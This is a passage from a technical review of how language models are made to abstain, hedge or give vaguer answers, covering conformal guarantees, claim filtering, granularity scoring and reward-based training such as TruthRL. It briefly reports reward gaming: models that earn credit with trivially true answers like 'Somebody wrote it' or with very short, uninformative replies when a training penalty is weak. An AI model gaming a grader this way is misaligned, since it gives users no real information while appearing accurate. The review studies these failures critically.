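The method works because, assuming no ties, the new person's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 scores. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the right season is on the list. The n + 1 in the formula accounts for the new person. With 100 calibration people, the 90th score would give only 90/101, or 89.1 percent, so the rule uses the 91st. Stricter targets need more calibration examples, at least 9 for a 10 percent error rate and at least 99 for 1 percent.

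These guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the new case could swap places with any calibration case without changing the probabilities. The assumption fails if users ask about more obscure people than those in the calibration set. It can also fail if the developer calibrates on unrestricted answers and later adds an instruction to answer in ten words, because the answers and their scores may change.

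The 10 percent is an average over new people and over possible calibration sets. Once the developer has fixed a threshold using one set of 99, the actual error rate varies around 10 percent with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The error rate may also be close to 0 for celebrities and 30 percent for minor officials. Ye, Pan and Li (2026) point out in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that no method can guarantee an exact rate for every individual prompt from a finite sample without further assumptions. Someone who reads "autumn or summer" therefore can't conclude that this particular list has a 90 percent chance of being right.

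In papers on conformal prediction, "coverage" means the probability that a list contains the right answer, not the share of questions that a system answers.

### Sets of possible answers

A system cannot score every possible answer to an open question, as it can with the four seasons. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) instead builds the list by sampling. The system generates responses one at a time and adds each one unless its quality score is too low or it is too similar to one already on the list. It stops when its confidence in the whole list is high enough or it reaches a maximum number of samples. In one example, the system writes reports on a chest X-ray. The first two samples mention problems that are not there, and the third is acceptable, so a list that includes the third counts as a success.

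This procedure has three thresholds, one each for quality, similarity and stopping. Quach and colleagues set them together using Learn-then-Test, a framework that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2021. The developer lists candidate settings and, for each one, uses the calibration data to test the hypothesis that its error rate is too high. A correction for the number of tests limits the chance of accepting any bad setting to a chosen level, such as 5 percent. Sometimes no setting passes. If one does, the developer can have 95 percent confidence, at that level, in the guarantee for the setting they use, which is stronger than a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets.

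Conformal risk control, a related method, is simpler but needs an error rate that cannot rise as the system becomes more cautious. For errors that either happen or don't, it selects the least cautious threshold at which

(errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration questions and a 10 percent target, it allows nine errors. Like split conformal prediction, it controls only the average rate.

Neither method can put a right answer on the list if the model never generates one. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the calibration set to estimate how often this happens. Suppose a model gives 20 responses to each of 99 calibration questions, and for 10 of the questions all 20 are wrong. Even listing all 20 responses would fail on those 10, so conformal risk control cannot guarantee an error rate below (10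 + 1)/100, or 11 percent. The paper gives the minimum as 10/100, but its rule for choosing a threshold requires the extra 1.

Li and colleagues tested five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on six sets of questions. The lists typically missed targets below the estimated minimum and consistently met targets above it. More samples lowered the minimum, with diminishing returns. An operator can use the estimate to tell when a 10 percent target cannot be met, but not to identify the questions on which every response is wrong.

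These results also depend on what counts as a correct answer. Li and colleagues accepted an answer if a program rated it similar enough to the reference. Such a criterion could be too lenient for short factual answers, since "15 June" and "16 June" are almost identical as text.

### Claim filtering

A longer reply can mix true and false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split each text into claims, give each a confidence score, and delete those that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, they find the lowest value for each calibration text such that all the remaining claims are true at that value and at every higher one.

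Suppose a text has four claims with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the second and fourth are false. The lowest safe threshold, which removes both false claims, is just above 0.7. It keeps only the first claim and also removes the true claim at 0.6. Every text has a safe threshold because an empty text counts as true. With 99 calibration texts and a target error rate of 10 percent, the developer finds the lowest safe threshold for each text and uses the 90th smallest. By the same ranking argument as before, a new text filtered at that threshold has at least a 90 percent probability of containing no false claims.

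Filtering GPT-4's outputs raised the share without a false claim from 30 to 80 percent on biographies, from 78 to 93 percent on factual questions from NaturalQuestions, and from 75 to 95 percent on math problems. The filter kept most of the claims.

The guarantee is again an average, so results can differ widely between topics. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) filtered texts on eight topics, aiming to leave 80 percent of the texts free of false claims. For Gemma 3 12B, a single threshold achieved this for 87.7 percent of the texts on movies but only 65.1 percent of those on artworks.

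The researchers then adapted the threshold to the prompt. They used part of the calibration data to train a small network that predicts a suitable threshold from the prompt, divided all scores by that prediction, and calibrated on the rest of the data. This changed the figures to 80.0 percent for movies and 81.2 percent for artworks. Across the eight topics, the average distance from the target fell from 6.5 to 0.9 percentage points, and for Mistral 7B from 3.6 to 0.9. But the formal guarantee still covers only the average, and results varied more between random splits of the data.

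"True" here means labeled as true, and the labels can be wrong. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o as the labeler and checked 40 of its labels against human judgments. Most of the disagreements were correct claims that GPT-4o had marked as wrong. Such errors would make the filter stricter than necessary.

### Abstention and its two error rates

If a reply is a single claim, such as "15 June", filtering either keeps it or deletes it, and deleting it amounts to abstaining. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues set the threshold for this decision with conformal risk control. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes the method as counting an error only when the system answers and is wrong, so abstentions and right answers both count as zero.

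This error rate is a share of all questions, unlike selective risk. Suppose one system answers 90 of 100 questions and another answers 10, and each gives 9 wrong answers. Both are wrong on 9 percent of all questions, so both meet a 10 percent target. But the first system's selective risk is 10 percent and the second's is 90 percent. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that selective risk is the more useful rate, since anyone can see whether a system has answered. A person reading a short answer wants to know how often such answers are wrong.

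Selective risk is harder to control because a stricter threshold can increase it, by removing right answers and leaving wrong ones. Conformal risk control therefore does not apply directly. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, instead calculate an upper confidence limit on selective risk for each threshold. They then choose the threshold at which the model answers the most questions while this limit stays below the target.

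A guarantee that holds with 95 percent confidence requires stronger evidence than conformal risk control does. Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 10 percent among answers that pass a threshold fixed in advance. If all 99 calibration answers pass, at most 4 may be wrong, compared with 9 under conformal risk control. If only 28 pass, there is too little evidence for the guarantee even when all 28 are right.

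Dong and Shinnou tested seven models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The table gives results for three of the models, using the less conservative of two confidence limits. Coverage is an average over the random splits of the data in which the method found a usable threshold.

| Model | Error rate without abstention | Coverage at a 5% target | Splits with no usable threshold at 5% | Coverage at a 10% target |
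|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 62% | 0 of 100 | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 24% | 34 of 100 | 52% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 30% | 99 of 100 | 57% |

Measured selective risk stayed below the target in nearly all cases. One exception was Vicuna 7B at the 5 percent target, where selective risk was 5.7 percent in the only split with a usable threshold. The experiments also did not quite match the theorem, which requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance and a correction for their number. They used every score in the calibration data as a candidate threshold and omitted the correction.

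Xu and colleagues first set the coverage, which is the share of questions the system answers. If the developer wants the system to answer half of all questions, split conformal prediction finds the uncertainty threshold that achieves this on average. The accuracy of those answers equals the model's overall accuracy times the share of its right answers that pass the threshold, divided by coverage. For example, if a model is right on 50 percent of all questions, and it answers half of all questions while keeping 80 percent of its right answers, then 80 percent of the answers it gives would be right (0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5).

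Xu and colleagues present a version of this formula as a guarantee, but it assumes the accuracy measured on the calibration set is exact. With 99 questions and an accuracy of 50 percent, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so their lower limit is better understood as an estimate.

Their main practical contribution is a better confidence score. It measures how much the parts of the model that store facts contribute to each token, how far they turn the model's internal representation, and how closely the result resembles the representations behind earlier right answers. On six datasets with Gemma 3 4B, the score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.86, which was 0.01 to 0.16 above the best of eight alternatives on each dataset. On average, 75.0 percent of the answers given were right, but this is a measured result and the method does not guarantee it. The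 score requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers used 80 percent of their labelled data to build it.

### What a length limit does to each guarantee

A developer may need to shorten the output further after applying the threshold. The table shows how this affects each guarantee if the developer does not recalibrate.

| What the guarantee covers | Removing more material | Rewriting the text |
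|---|---|---|
| Every remaining claim is true (claim filtering) | Holds if whole claims go and no remaining claim depends on them | Can fail |
| The list contains a right answer (answer sets) | Can fail | Can fail |
| The system rarely answers and is wrong (abstention) | Holds if the system withholds whole answers | Can fail |
| Few of the answers given are wrong (selective risk) | Can fail | Can fail |

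Claim filtering works best under a length limit. If all the claims in a text are true, any subset of them is too, so software can drop more claims by any rule, such as removing the least relevant first. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) uses the same property in describing the method, where a higher threshold can only remove claims.

The cut has to fall between claims, though. If a hard stop shortens "The drug is safe for adults with healthy kidneys" to "The drug is safe", the result is a broader claim that nobody has checked. The guarantee also doesn't cover omissions, such as the missing trial length in Llama's summary of the dulaglutide study.

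Answer sets are much more fragile, because shortening one can remove the only right answer. Suppose 90 of 100 lists contain the right date, but the form has room for only one date. The guarantee does not determine how often the displayed date is right, and that date could be wrong every time. Merging answers that mean the same thing, such as "15 June" and "June 15th", saves space safely. Li and colleagues merged near-identical responses and got consistently shorter lists.

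If the list is still too long, the developer can apply the limit before calibration. Suppose the form has room for two dates, and for 13 of 99 calibration questions neither of the top two is right. The lowest error rate the developer can guarantee is then 14 percent, by the formula for conformal risk control.

Another option is to replace any list that doesn't fit with "I don't know". Still, at most 10 percent of all questions will get a list that lacks a right answer. But if only 50 of 100 lists fit, and those 50 include all 10 that lack a right answer, 20 percent of the displayed lists will lack one. Li and colleagues report that ambiguous questions typically need longer lists, so a fixed limit would affect those questions most.

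Withholding answers has a similar effect on a system that gives one answer or abstains. In the earlier example, a system answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 12 wrong. If it withholds 30 of its right answers because they are too long for the field, it still answers 12 percent of all questions wrongly, but its selective risk rises from 15 percent (12/80) to 24 percent (12/50).

Rewriting can void any of these guarantees. A model that compresses three verified claims into one ten-word sentence may introduce an error that calibration did not account for, because the calibration data contain no such sentences. The solution is to calibrate on final text produced with the same length instruction, cuts and rewriting as in actual use.

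Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem for claim filtering allows rewriting. It doesn't require each stricter version of a text to be part of the previous one, only that the strictest version make no claims, so a system could replace doubtful claims with vaguer ones. The drawback is that someone must label the rewritten text at each threshold. Conformal risk control may not work with rewriting, since a rewrite at a stricter threshold could introduce a new error, but Learn-then-Test can handle this. If total tokens are capped, the system must also decide when the model should stop reasoning, and researchers have developed calibrated rules for that too.

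### Do filtered answers keep enough content?

A system can meet most of these targets by returning nothing, so critics object that filtered answers may be empty or incoherent. Experiments by Rubashevskii and colleagues provide good evidence for this. A single threshold with an 80 percent target removed between 81 and 90 percent of Mistral 7B's claims, depending on the topic, including 82.2 percent of the correct claims. Adapting the threshold to the prompt removed fewer claims on some topics and more on others, but the share of correct claims removed barely changed (82.0 percent).

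Mohri and Hashimoto kept most of GPT-4's claims, so how many claims are lost depends on the model, the task and the confidence score. The best score that Rubashevskii and colleagues tried was poor at identifying Mistral's false claims. Its PR-AUC was 0.36, compared with 0.19 for random scores and 1 for perfect detection.

Heavy deletion matters less when the reply must be short anyway. Mistral's filtered texts still contained 3.7 claims on average, about as many as a short reply can hold. But a filter keeps the claims most likely to be true, which may not be the ones the user asked for. If someone asks when a judge took office, a filtered reply might contain only the judge's name and country.

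One remedy is to train the confidence score to keep more true claims. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, did this for step-by-step reasoning, where deleting a claim can leave the text incoherent. In a proof that √2 is irrational, the claim that p² is even makes sense only with the earlier step p² = 2q². *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* had addressed this problem by keeping a claim only if all the claims it depends on also remain, but with hand-designed scores, that method removed up to 60 percent of true claims at strict targets.

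Hittesdorf and colleagues replaced the filter's yes-or-no decisions with smooth approximations during training so that they could adjust the score to retain more true claims. After training, they applied the original filter, which preserves the guarantee. Filtering with the trained score kept up to 141 percent more true claims on mathematics problems and up to 61 percent more on a mixed set of questions. The mathematics set had only 202 problems.

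A more radical approach chooses among complete responses instead of deleting parts of one. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) generate 20 responses, multiply the confidence scores of the claims in each, and pick at random among the responses whose product passes a calibrated threshold. Abstention is always an option, with a starting weight of 10 percent. The system abstains 10 percent of the time if all 20 responses pass, 53 percent of the time if only two pass (0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1)), and always if none pass.

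Multiplying the scores favors responses with few claims. If every claim has a score of 0.95, the product is 0.90 for two claims and 0.60 for ten. This suits short replies, but it could also favor a reply that omits what the user needs.

In a comparison using Llama 3.3 70B on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems, posterior sampling and claim filtering both met their targets. On mathematics, filtering produced very high rates of incomplete solutions once the target reached 60 percent. Excluding abstentions, posterior sampling produced more complete solutions as the target rose.

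The results for biographies were mixed. As targets rose, quality as rated by GPT-5.4 declined less with posterior sampling than with filtering, again excluding abstentions. When abstentions were included, filtering scored higher, so GPT-5.4 rated a heavily cut biography above none. Among the biographies given, the share without any false claim was also slightly lower with posterior sampling. The guarantee allows this because it counts every abstention as a success.

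For a reply of a few sentences, posterior sampling could remove the need for cutting. If the developer discards overlong responses both before calibration and in use, every remaining candidate already fits. Emmenegger and colleagues did not test this. When the answer is a single date, cutting cannot make it incoherent, and the only drawback of a strict guarantee is that the system answers fewer questions.

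## When is a less specific answer better than a refusal?

Deleting doubtful claims can make a biography more reliable, but an answer such as "22 March 1958" contains only one claim, so deleting it leaves nothing. A less specific answer can keep the part that the model gets right. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, ChatGPT gave three wrong dates for Mark Bils's birth in three replies (22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958), but the year was correct each time.

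A less specific answer can fit where a hedge would not, because it is often shorter than the specific one. "1958" is shorter than a full date, "the 1950s" is only two words, and "Essex" or "England" is shorter than "Westcliff-on-Sea". But this works only if the model's attempts have something in common. DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday (1 January, 15 June and 3 July) don't share a month or season. None falls in autumn, so summarizing them would not produce "sometime in autumn".

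### Scoring answers at several levels of detail

The same paper introduced a scoring method called GRANOLA, which lists the correct answers to each question from most to least specific. If the question is who wrote *The Adding Machine*, the list is "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright". An answer is accurate if it matches any level. A separate informativeness score is 1 for the most specific level, lower for each step down, and 0 for wrong answers and abstentions.

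The researchers also proposed DRAG (decoding with response aggregation), which has the model answer a question several times and then uses a second prompt to find what the answers have in common. If they share nothing meaningful, the system replies "I don't know".

With ordinary decoding, Google's PaLM 2-M got 50 percent of the questions wrong. DRAG and prompts that allowed abstention each cut this to between 35 and 37 percent. But the model abstained on about 20 percent of questions when prompts allowed it to, compared with 7 percent under DRAG. Correct but less specific answers rose from about 5 to 20 percent with DRAG, so DRAG replaced most of the abstentions with true answers at a similar error rate.

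Some of those answers may be guesses, since a model can answer "Russia" for the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name. Such an answer is often true, but it adds little to what the reader could infer from the name.

### How sure must a model be?

Chow's rule extends easily to vaguer answers. Suppose a vaguer answer has probability q of being right and earns g points if it is, where g is less than 1. Its expected score is qg − (1 − q)λ, which is above 0 when

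q > λ/(g + λ).

A model must be more confident in a less useful answer for that answer to be better than abstaining. An answer that gives no useful information, such as "on some day of the year", is never better than abstaining.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, set g by how far an answer narrows the possibilities:

g = log(N₀/N)/log(N₀/N₁).

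N₀ is the range of possibilities before the answer, N is the range left after it, and N₁ is the range the most specific answer would leave. For dates, they set N₀ to 1,000 years and N₁ to one day. The table applies their formula to two error penalties.

| Answer | Value if right (g) | Threshold at λ = 1 | Threshold at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact day | 1.00 | 50% | 75% |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% | 85% |
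| Decade | 0.36 | 74% | 89% |
| Century | 0.18 | 85% | 94% |

"Sometime in autumn" narrows a birthday from 365 days to about 91, so it is worth 0.23 points. At λ = 1, a model should give this answer only if it is at least 81 percent sure of the season. It should also check whether a more specific answer has a higher expected score.

### Conformal Linguistic Calibration

DRAG does not guarantee how often its answers are true. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, add a guarantee by using labelled questions to decide how vague the answers should be. One of their examples is the question "When did Brexit happen?" With 20 invented samples and a required mass of 0.75, meaning that the answer must cover at least 75 percent of the samples, the method works as follows:

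1. **Sample answers.** The model answers 20 times. It gives 2020 in 11 replies, 2019 in five and 2016 in four.
2. **Group them by meaning.** A language model lists the distinct answers, so that "2020" and "in 2020" count as one. The three groups hold 55, 25 and 20 percent of the samples.
3. **Build nested sets.** The smallest set holds only the most common answer, 2020. The method then adds the answer closest in meaning, 2019, and finally 2016.
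4. **Write a claim for each set.** A language model writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and none outside it. For the three sets, these could be "in 2020", "in 2019 or 2020" and "between 2016 and 2020".
5. **Apply the required mass.** The set with only 2020 holds 55 percent of the samples, which is too few. Adding 2019 brings it to 80 percent, so the system answers "in 2019 or 2020". This is true, since the United Kingdom left the European Union on 31 January 2020.

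The method adds the closest answer rather than the next most common one because sets of nearby answers are easier to describe. If 2016 appeared in five samples and 2019 in four, the system would still add 2019 first and reach exactly 75 percent. Describing a set of 2020 and 2016 would require a claim that skips the years between them.

The developer chooses the required mass by running these steps on calibration questions and using Learn-then-Test, which can handle rewritten text, to find values that keep the rate of false claims below a target. A mass of 0.75 does not mean that the answer has a 75 percent chance of being true, because if the model is usually wrong about a subject, even a claim that covers all its samples may be false.

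Jiang and colleagues describe a claim by the set of possible worlds in which it would be true. "15 June" is true in few of them and "sometime in summer" in more. "I don't know" rules out none, so they treat abstention as the vaguest possible answer. This neatly puts all the options on one scale, but it ignores a difference that matters to readers. "On some day of the year" also rules out nothing, yet it looks like an answer, while a reader who gets "I don't know" knows to look elsewhere.

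### Results on short questions

The researchers tested the method with Llama 3 8B, taking 100 samples per question, and used GPT-4o to write the vaguer claims. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and from Natural Questions, which supplied 4,289 questions drawn from real Google searches. The researchers used half of each set for calibration and half for testing.

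On both sets, accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer and stayed within the guaranteed range. With vague enough claims, the system exceeded GPT-4o's accuracy of 38.2 percent on SimpleQA. But the guarantees on SimpleQA were weak. The error targets ran from 55 to 95 percent, so even the strictest guaranteed only that 45 percent of the answers would be true.

The method also did much better on SimpleQA than a system that abstained when too few samples agreed. Jiang and colleagues matched, for example, claims that covered 80 percent of the samples with abstention on 80 percent of the questions, but the two don't necessarily give the reader the same amount of information.

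Because generating so many samples takes a lot of computation, they also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rewrite claims directly, using 3,770 examples from the two question sets. On claims from biographies, which were not in the training data, the rewriter increased the share of supported claims and followed the requested confidence level better than the original model. It left "The United States was founded on July 4th, 1776" unchanged at every level shown, but when asked to be somewhat confident, it kept only the year in "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994".

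### Answers that are true but useless

When asked to be confident, the same rewriter replaced Díaz's birthday with "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". This is longer than the date, and the reader learns almost nothing from it. For another person, it wrote that no information about the birthdate was available, but the model's lack of that information doesn't mean that none exists.

The accuracy measure does not penalize vague answers. The grading instructions accept "Something" when the right answer is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" for the author of *The Great Gatsby*. They count "I don't know" as not attempted, although "Somebody wrote it" rules out no more possible authors. A system could therefore get a perfect score without giving any information.

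Jiang and colleagues reply to this objection first by pointing out that accuracy stayed close to the guaranteed minimum, which suggests that the system wasn't mostly giving trivially true answers. They also measured informativeness, counting a claim as more informative the less probability another model assigned it given the question. Informativeness fell steadily as the required mass rose, whereas Llama, when prompted to be vaguer, often went straight to "someone" or "something". The method offers finer control than prompting, but neither result shows that readers would prefer its answers to "I don't know".

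How much an answer helps also depends on what the reader already knows. The table shows scores for the Brexit answers for two readers at λ = 1, assuming the shares of samples are accurate probabilities. The scores use Ellinger and Groh's formula, with a single year as the most specific answer. One reader starts with a range of 1,000 years, while the other already knows that Brexit happened between 2011 and 2020.

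| Answer | Share of samples | Expected score, 1,000-year range | Expected score, 10-year range |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2020" | 55% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "2019 or 2020" | 80% | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| "Between 2016 and 2020" | 100% | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| "I don't know" | n/a | 0 | 0 |

The widest range is best for a reader who knows little about the subject, but a better-informed reader learns little from it. A scoring rule that assumes readers know less than they do will favor answers that are too vague.

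### Newer methods and their limits

Ellinger and Groh trained four models to choose the level of detail themselves. For each question about the birth or death of a well-known person, they sampled 20 answers from the model and found the most specific value that at least 16 agreed on. They trained the model to give that value, or to say "I don't know" if there was none. The table shows scores for dates, multiplied by 100, at λ = 1. Always abstaining would score 0.

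| Model | Ordinary answer | Permission to abstain | DRAG | One fixed level | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −73.5 | −71.2 | −35.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | −19.7 | −32.6 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.0 | 19.9 | 36.1 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

With ordinary answers, three of the four models scored below 0, which is the score for never answering. Reducing every date to the year (or the century, for LFM2.5) raised all four above 0. Software can shorten the dates without the model generating extra tokens. The researchers chose the level of precision that scored best on the test questions, so the gain may be smaller on other questions. For places, a fixed level of precision still left three of the models below 0.

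Training worked less well for Gemma. On new kinds of questions, an automatic judge preferred Gemma's original answer in 1,103 comparisons, and in 916 of these the trained model had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer. Generic answers such as "an author" also won more often than they lost against every model, trained or not. The comparison ranked right answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers, and the models were often wrong. *InFact*, a 2025 paper, addresses this problem more directly with a training reward that increases with the specificity of a right answer and is negative for a wrong one.

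In longer texts, making a claim vaguer is an alternative to deleting it. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 prompts and kept each claim, made it vaguer or deleted it. Supported claims scored 1 point, or 0.6 if made vaguer, and unsupported claims lost 1 point. The average score per claim was 0.846 without editing, 0.902 with deletion alone and 0.913 when vaguer claims were also allowed. Allowing vaguer claims added little, partly because 92 percent of the original claims already had support.

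Whether a less specific answer helps readers seems to depend on how often the original is wrong. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had language models compare the usefulness of original answers and versions with vaguer claims. The judges preferred the vaguer version in 58 of 100 pairs and the original in 21. For GPT-5.2, however, they preferred the original in 12 of 20 pairs and the vaguer version in three, often because the original was about as accurate and more detailed. At a strict threshold, one edited text included the nearly empty claim that "Buildings would be designed with structural elements."

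Some sets of answers also have no short description. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, 100 samples contained an average of 24.5 distinct answers, far too many to list in ten words. Even a natural description can be long. In one case, the method replaced "Kiev" with "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" when "Ukraine" would have been enough.

A developer can avoid long lists by allowing only sets that have a short description. *Conformal Structured Prediction* (Zhang, Li and Bastani, 2024) limits answers to forms such as a few intervals of years, or a broad label such as "gymnastic apparatus" in place of "balance beam". Calibrating with this restriction in place preserves the guarantee. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (den Hengst, Blin and colleagues, 2025) lets the developer trade the number of labels against how many specific answers they cover. Both approaches need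 a suitable set of categories or intervals. Dates and places have them, but two unrelated authors may share no category more useful than "author".

### Choosing between a hedge, a vaguer answer and abstention

A vaguer answer is the best choice when the model's attempts agree at a broader level, such as the year but not the exact date, and the reader can use an answer at that level. For example, "1958" is very useful to someone looking for a school yearbook. If the answer goes into a form, the field must accept a year without a day and month.

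A hedge is better than a less specific answer when one answer is much more likely than the others and easy to check. Someone with access to a register can look up "Possibly 15 June" at once, but "sometime in summer" leaves about 90 days to search. A hedge also suits names, because "an American playwright" is little help in finding an author.

Abstaining is best when the reader needs an exact value and cannot check a doubtful one, as with a drug dose. It is also best when a less specific answer would only repeat what the question implies.

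A model with room for two words can combine a vaguer answer with a hedge, as in "Probably 1958". Ellinger and Groh point out that "probably" before a full date doesn't show whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. In "Probably 1958", it can only refer to the year. They suggest this combination but have not tested it.

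## How are models trained to abstain?

A developer can make a model abstain by using a prompt or a threshold on a confidence score, or can train the model to abstain by itself. A model trained this way doesn't need extra samples or a separate scoring step when it answers. But this training often leads to fewer right answers, and recent evidence suggests that a threshold on a well-trained model works about as well as training it to abstain.

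### Learning from edited examples

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy example replies. If every example contains a full answer, the model also learns to answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) instead fitted the examples to the model's knowledge. They asked the model each training question once, then added "I am sure" after the reference answer in the training data if the model's answer matched it, and "I am unsure" if it didn't.

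The tests used models of 3 to 13 billion parameters and scored how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones (100 is perfect). On multiple-choice questions from subjects covered in training, LLaMA 13B scored 69 with the method and 52 after ordinary fine-tuning. The method did not always help. On short factual questions from new subjects, LLaMA 7B scored 75 with the method and 78 after ordinary fine-tuning.

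Adding "I am unsure" after an answer only hedges it. Later studies often use a version of R-Tuning that instead replaces the whole answer with "I don't know" when the model does not know the answer.

A longer reply can be partly right. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes a way to keep the parts that a model can get right:

1. Show the model four example replies and have it answer each training question several times.
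2. Pick one of its responses. A less accurate one produces a more cautious model.
3. Split the response into fragments, such as single facts or steps of a solution.
4. Have a larger model, which sees the reference answer, find the errors.
5. Delete the wrong facts. In a step-by-step solution, replace the first wrong step and everything after it with "Unsure from here".
6. Fine-tune the model on the edited responses.

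If the third of five steps is wrong, the model learns to give two steps and then stop. The researchers applied this training to biographies, mathematics, medical questions and code. With a cautious setting, 87 percent of the fragments that Llama 3 70B gave were correct, compared with 51 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. But the cautious model gave only about half as much of the correct content that a full answer needs.

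HALT usually balanced correctness and completeness better than the alternatives, including models trained on responses with the last fragments cut off to match the average length of HALT's. Shorter responses alone therefore don't explain the gain.

In another version of HALT for mathematics, medicine and code, the model marks doubtful fragments as "Uncertain" instead of deleting them, though the marks take up space. Replies were about as accurate as with ordinary HALT when the marked fragments were left out, and about as complete as after ordinary fine-tuning when readers ignored the marks.

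### Rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Rewarding only right answers encourages the model to guess rather than abstain.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which are the payoffs in Chow's rule with an error penalty of 1. It compared this with a reward that gave −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers. The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, averaged over four question sets that the models answered from memory.

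| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 |
| R-Tuning with "I don't know" | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 | 9.8 / 11.3 / 78.9 |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

With TruthRL, Llama gave 5.7 fewer right answers per 100 questions than with a reward for right answers only, but it also gave 42.8 fewer wrong ones. Qwen gave 10.0 fewer right answers and 57.7 fewer wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, the trade is worthwhile when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.13 points for Llama or 0.17 for Qwen. Compared with prompting alone, TruthRL reduced right answers by only 1.1 per 100 questions for Llama and 4.1 for Qwen.

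When the models received retrieved documents, TruthRL raised Llama's share of right answers from 37.7 percent with prompting to 44.4 percent. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, both models still scored slightly below 0 at an error penalty of 1, with and without documents, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used an even simpler reward. A response gets 1 point if another model finds no contradiction between it and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer. Chow's rule implies that a model trained this way should answer only when it is certain.

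A second term in the training objective, the KL penalty, keeps the model answering by deducting more points the further its output probabilities move from those of the original model. The model can then raise its score with the least penalty by keeping answers that are likely right and replacing those that are likely wrong with abstentions.

After training, Qwen3 8B abstained on 55.2 percent of PopQA questions and 27.5 percent of questions from GPQA, a hard science test. On PopQA, wrong answers fell from 71.2 to 26.8 percent of all questions, while right answers fell from about 20 to 18 percent. On GPQA, wrong answers fell from 50.0 to 28.3 percent and right answers from about 49 to 44 percent. When Chen and colleagues instructed the trained model to always give its best guess, it was as accurate as before training on both sets, so it could still produce the right answers it had withheld.

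Only 40.2 percent of the remaining PopQA answers were right, up from 22.3 percent, so with an error penalty of 1 the model would again have scored higher by never answering.

The strength of the KL penalty also affects length. When the penalty was too weak, the model raised its reward by writing very short, uninformative replies. With a suitable penalty, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6).

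A fixed reward gives every abstention the same score, even when the model usually gets the question right. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the reward depend on the model's other attempts at the same question. With their default settings, an abstention earns about 0.44 points if the model gives three wrong answers and no right ones, and loses the same amount if it gives three right answers and no wrong ones. In tests with retrieved documents, they report fewer errors and a 30.8 percent lower average calibration error.

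### How normalization erases the penalty

If wrong answers are very harmful, a developer might set the error penalty to 9 instead of 1, but with a common training algorithm, the higher penalty can make almost no difference.

The algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which both Wei and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used. It compares each response with the others to the same question and calculates an advantage

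A = (R − R̄)/σ,

where R is the response's reward, R̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

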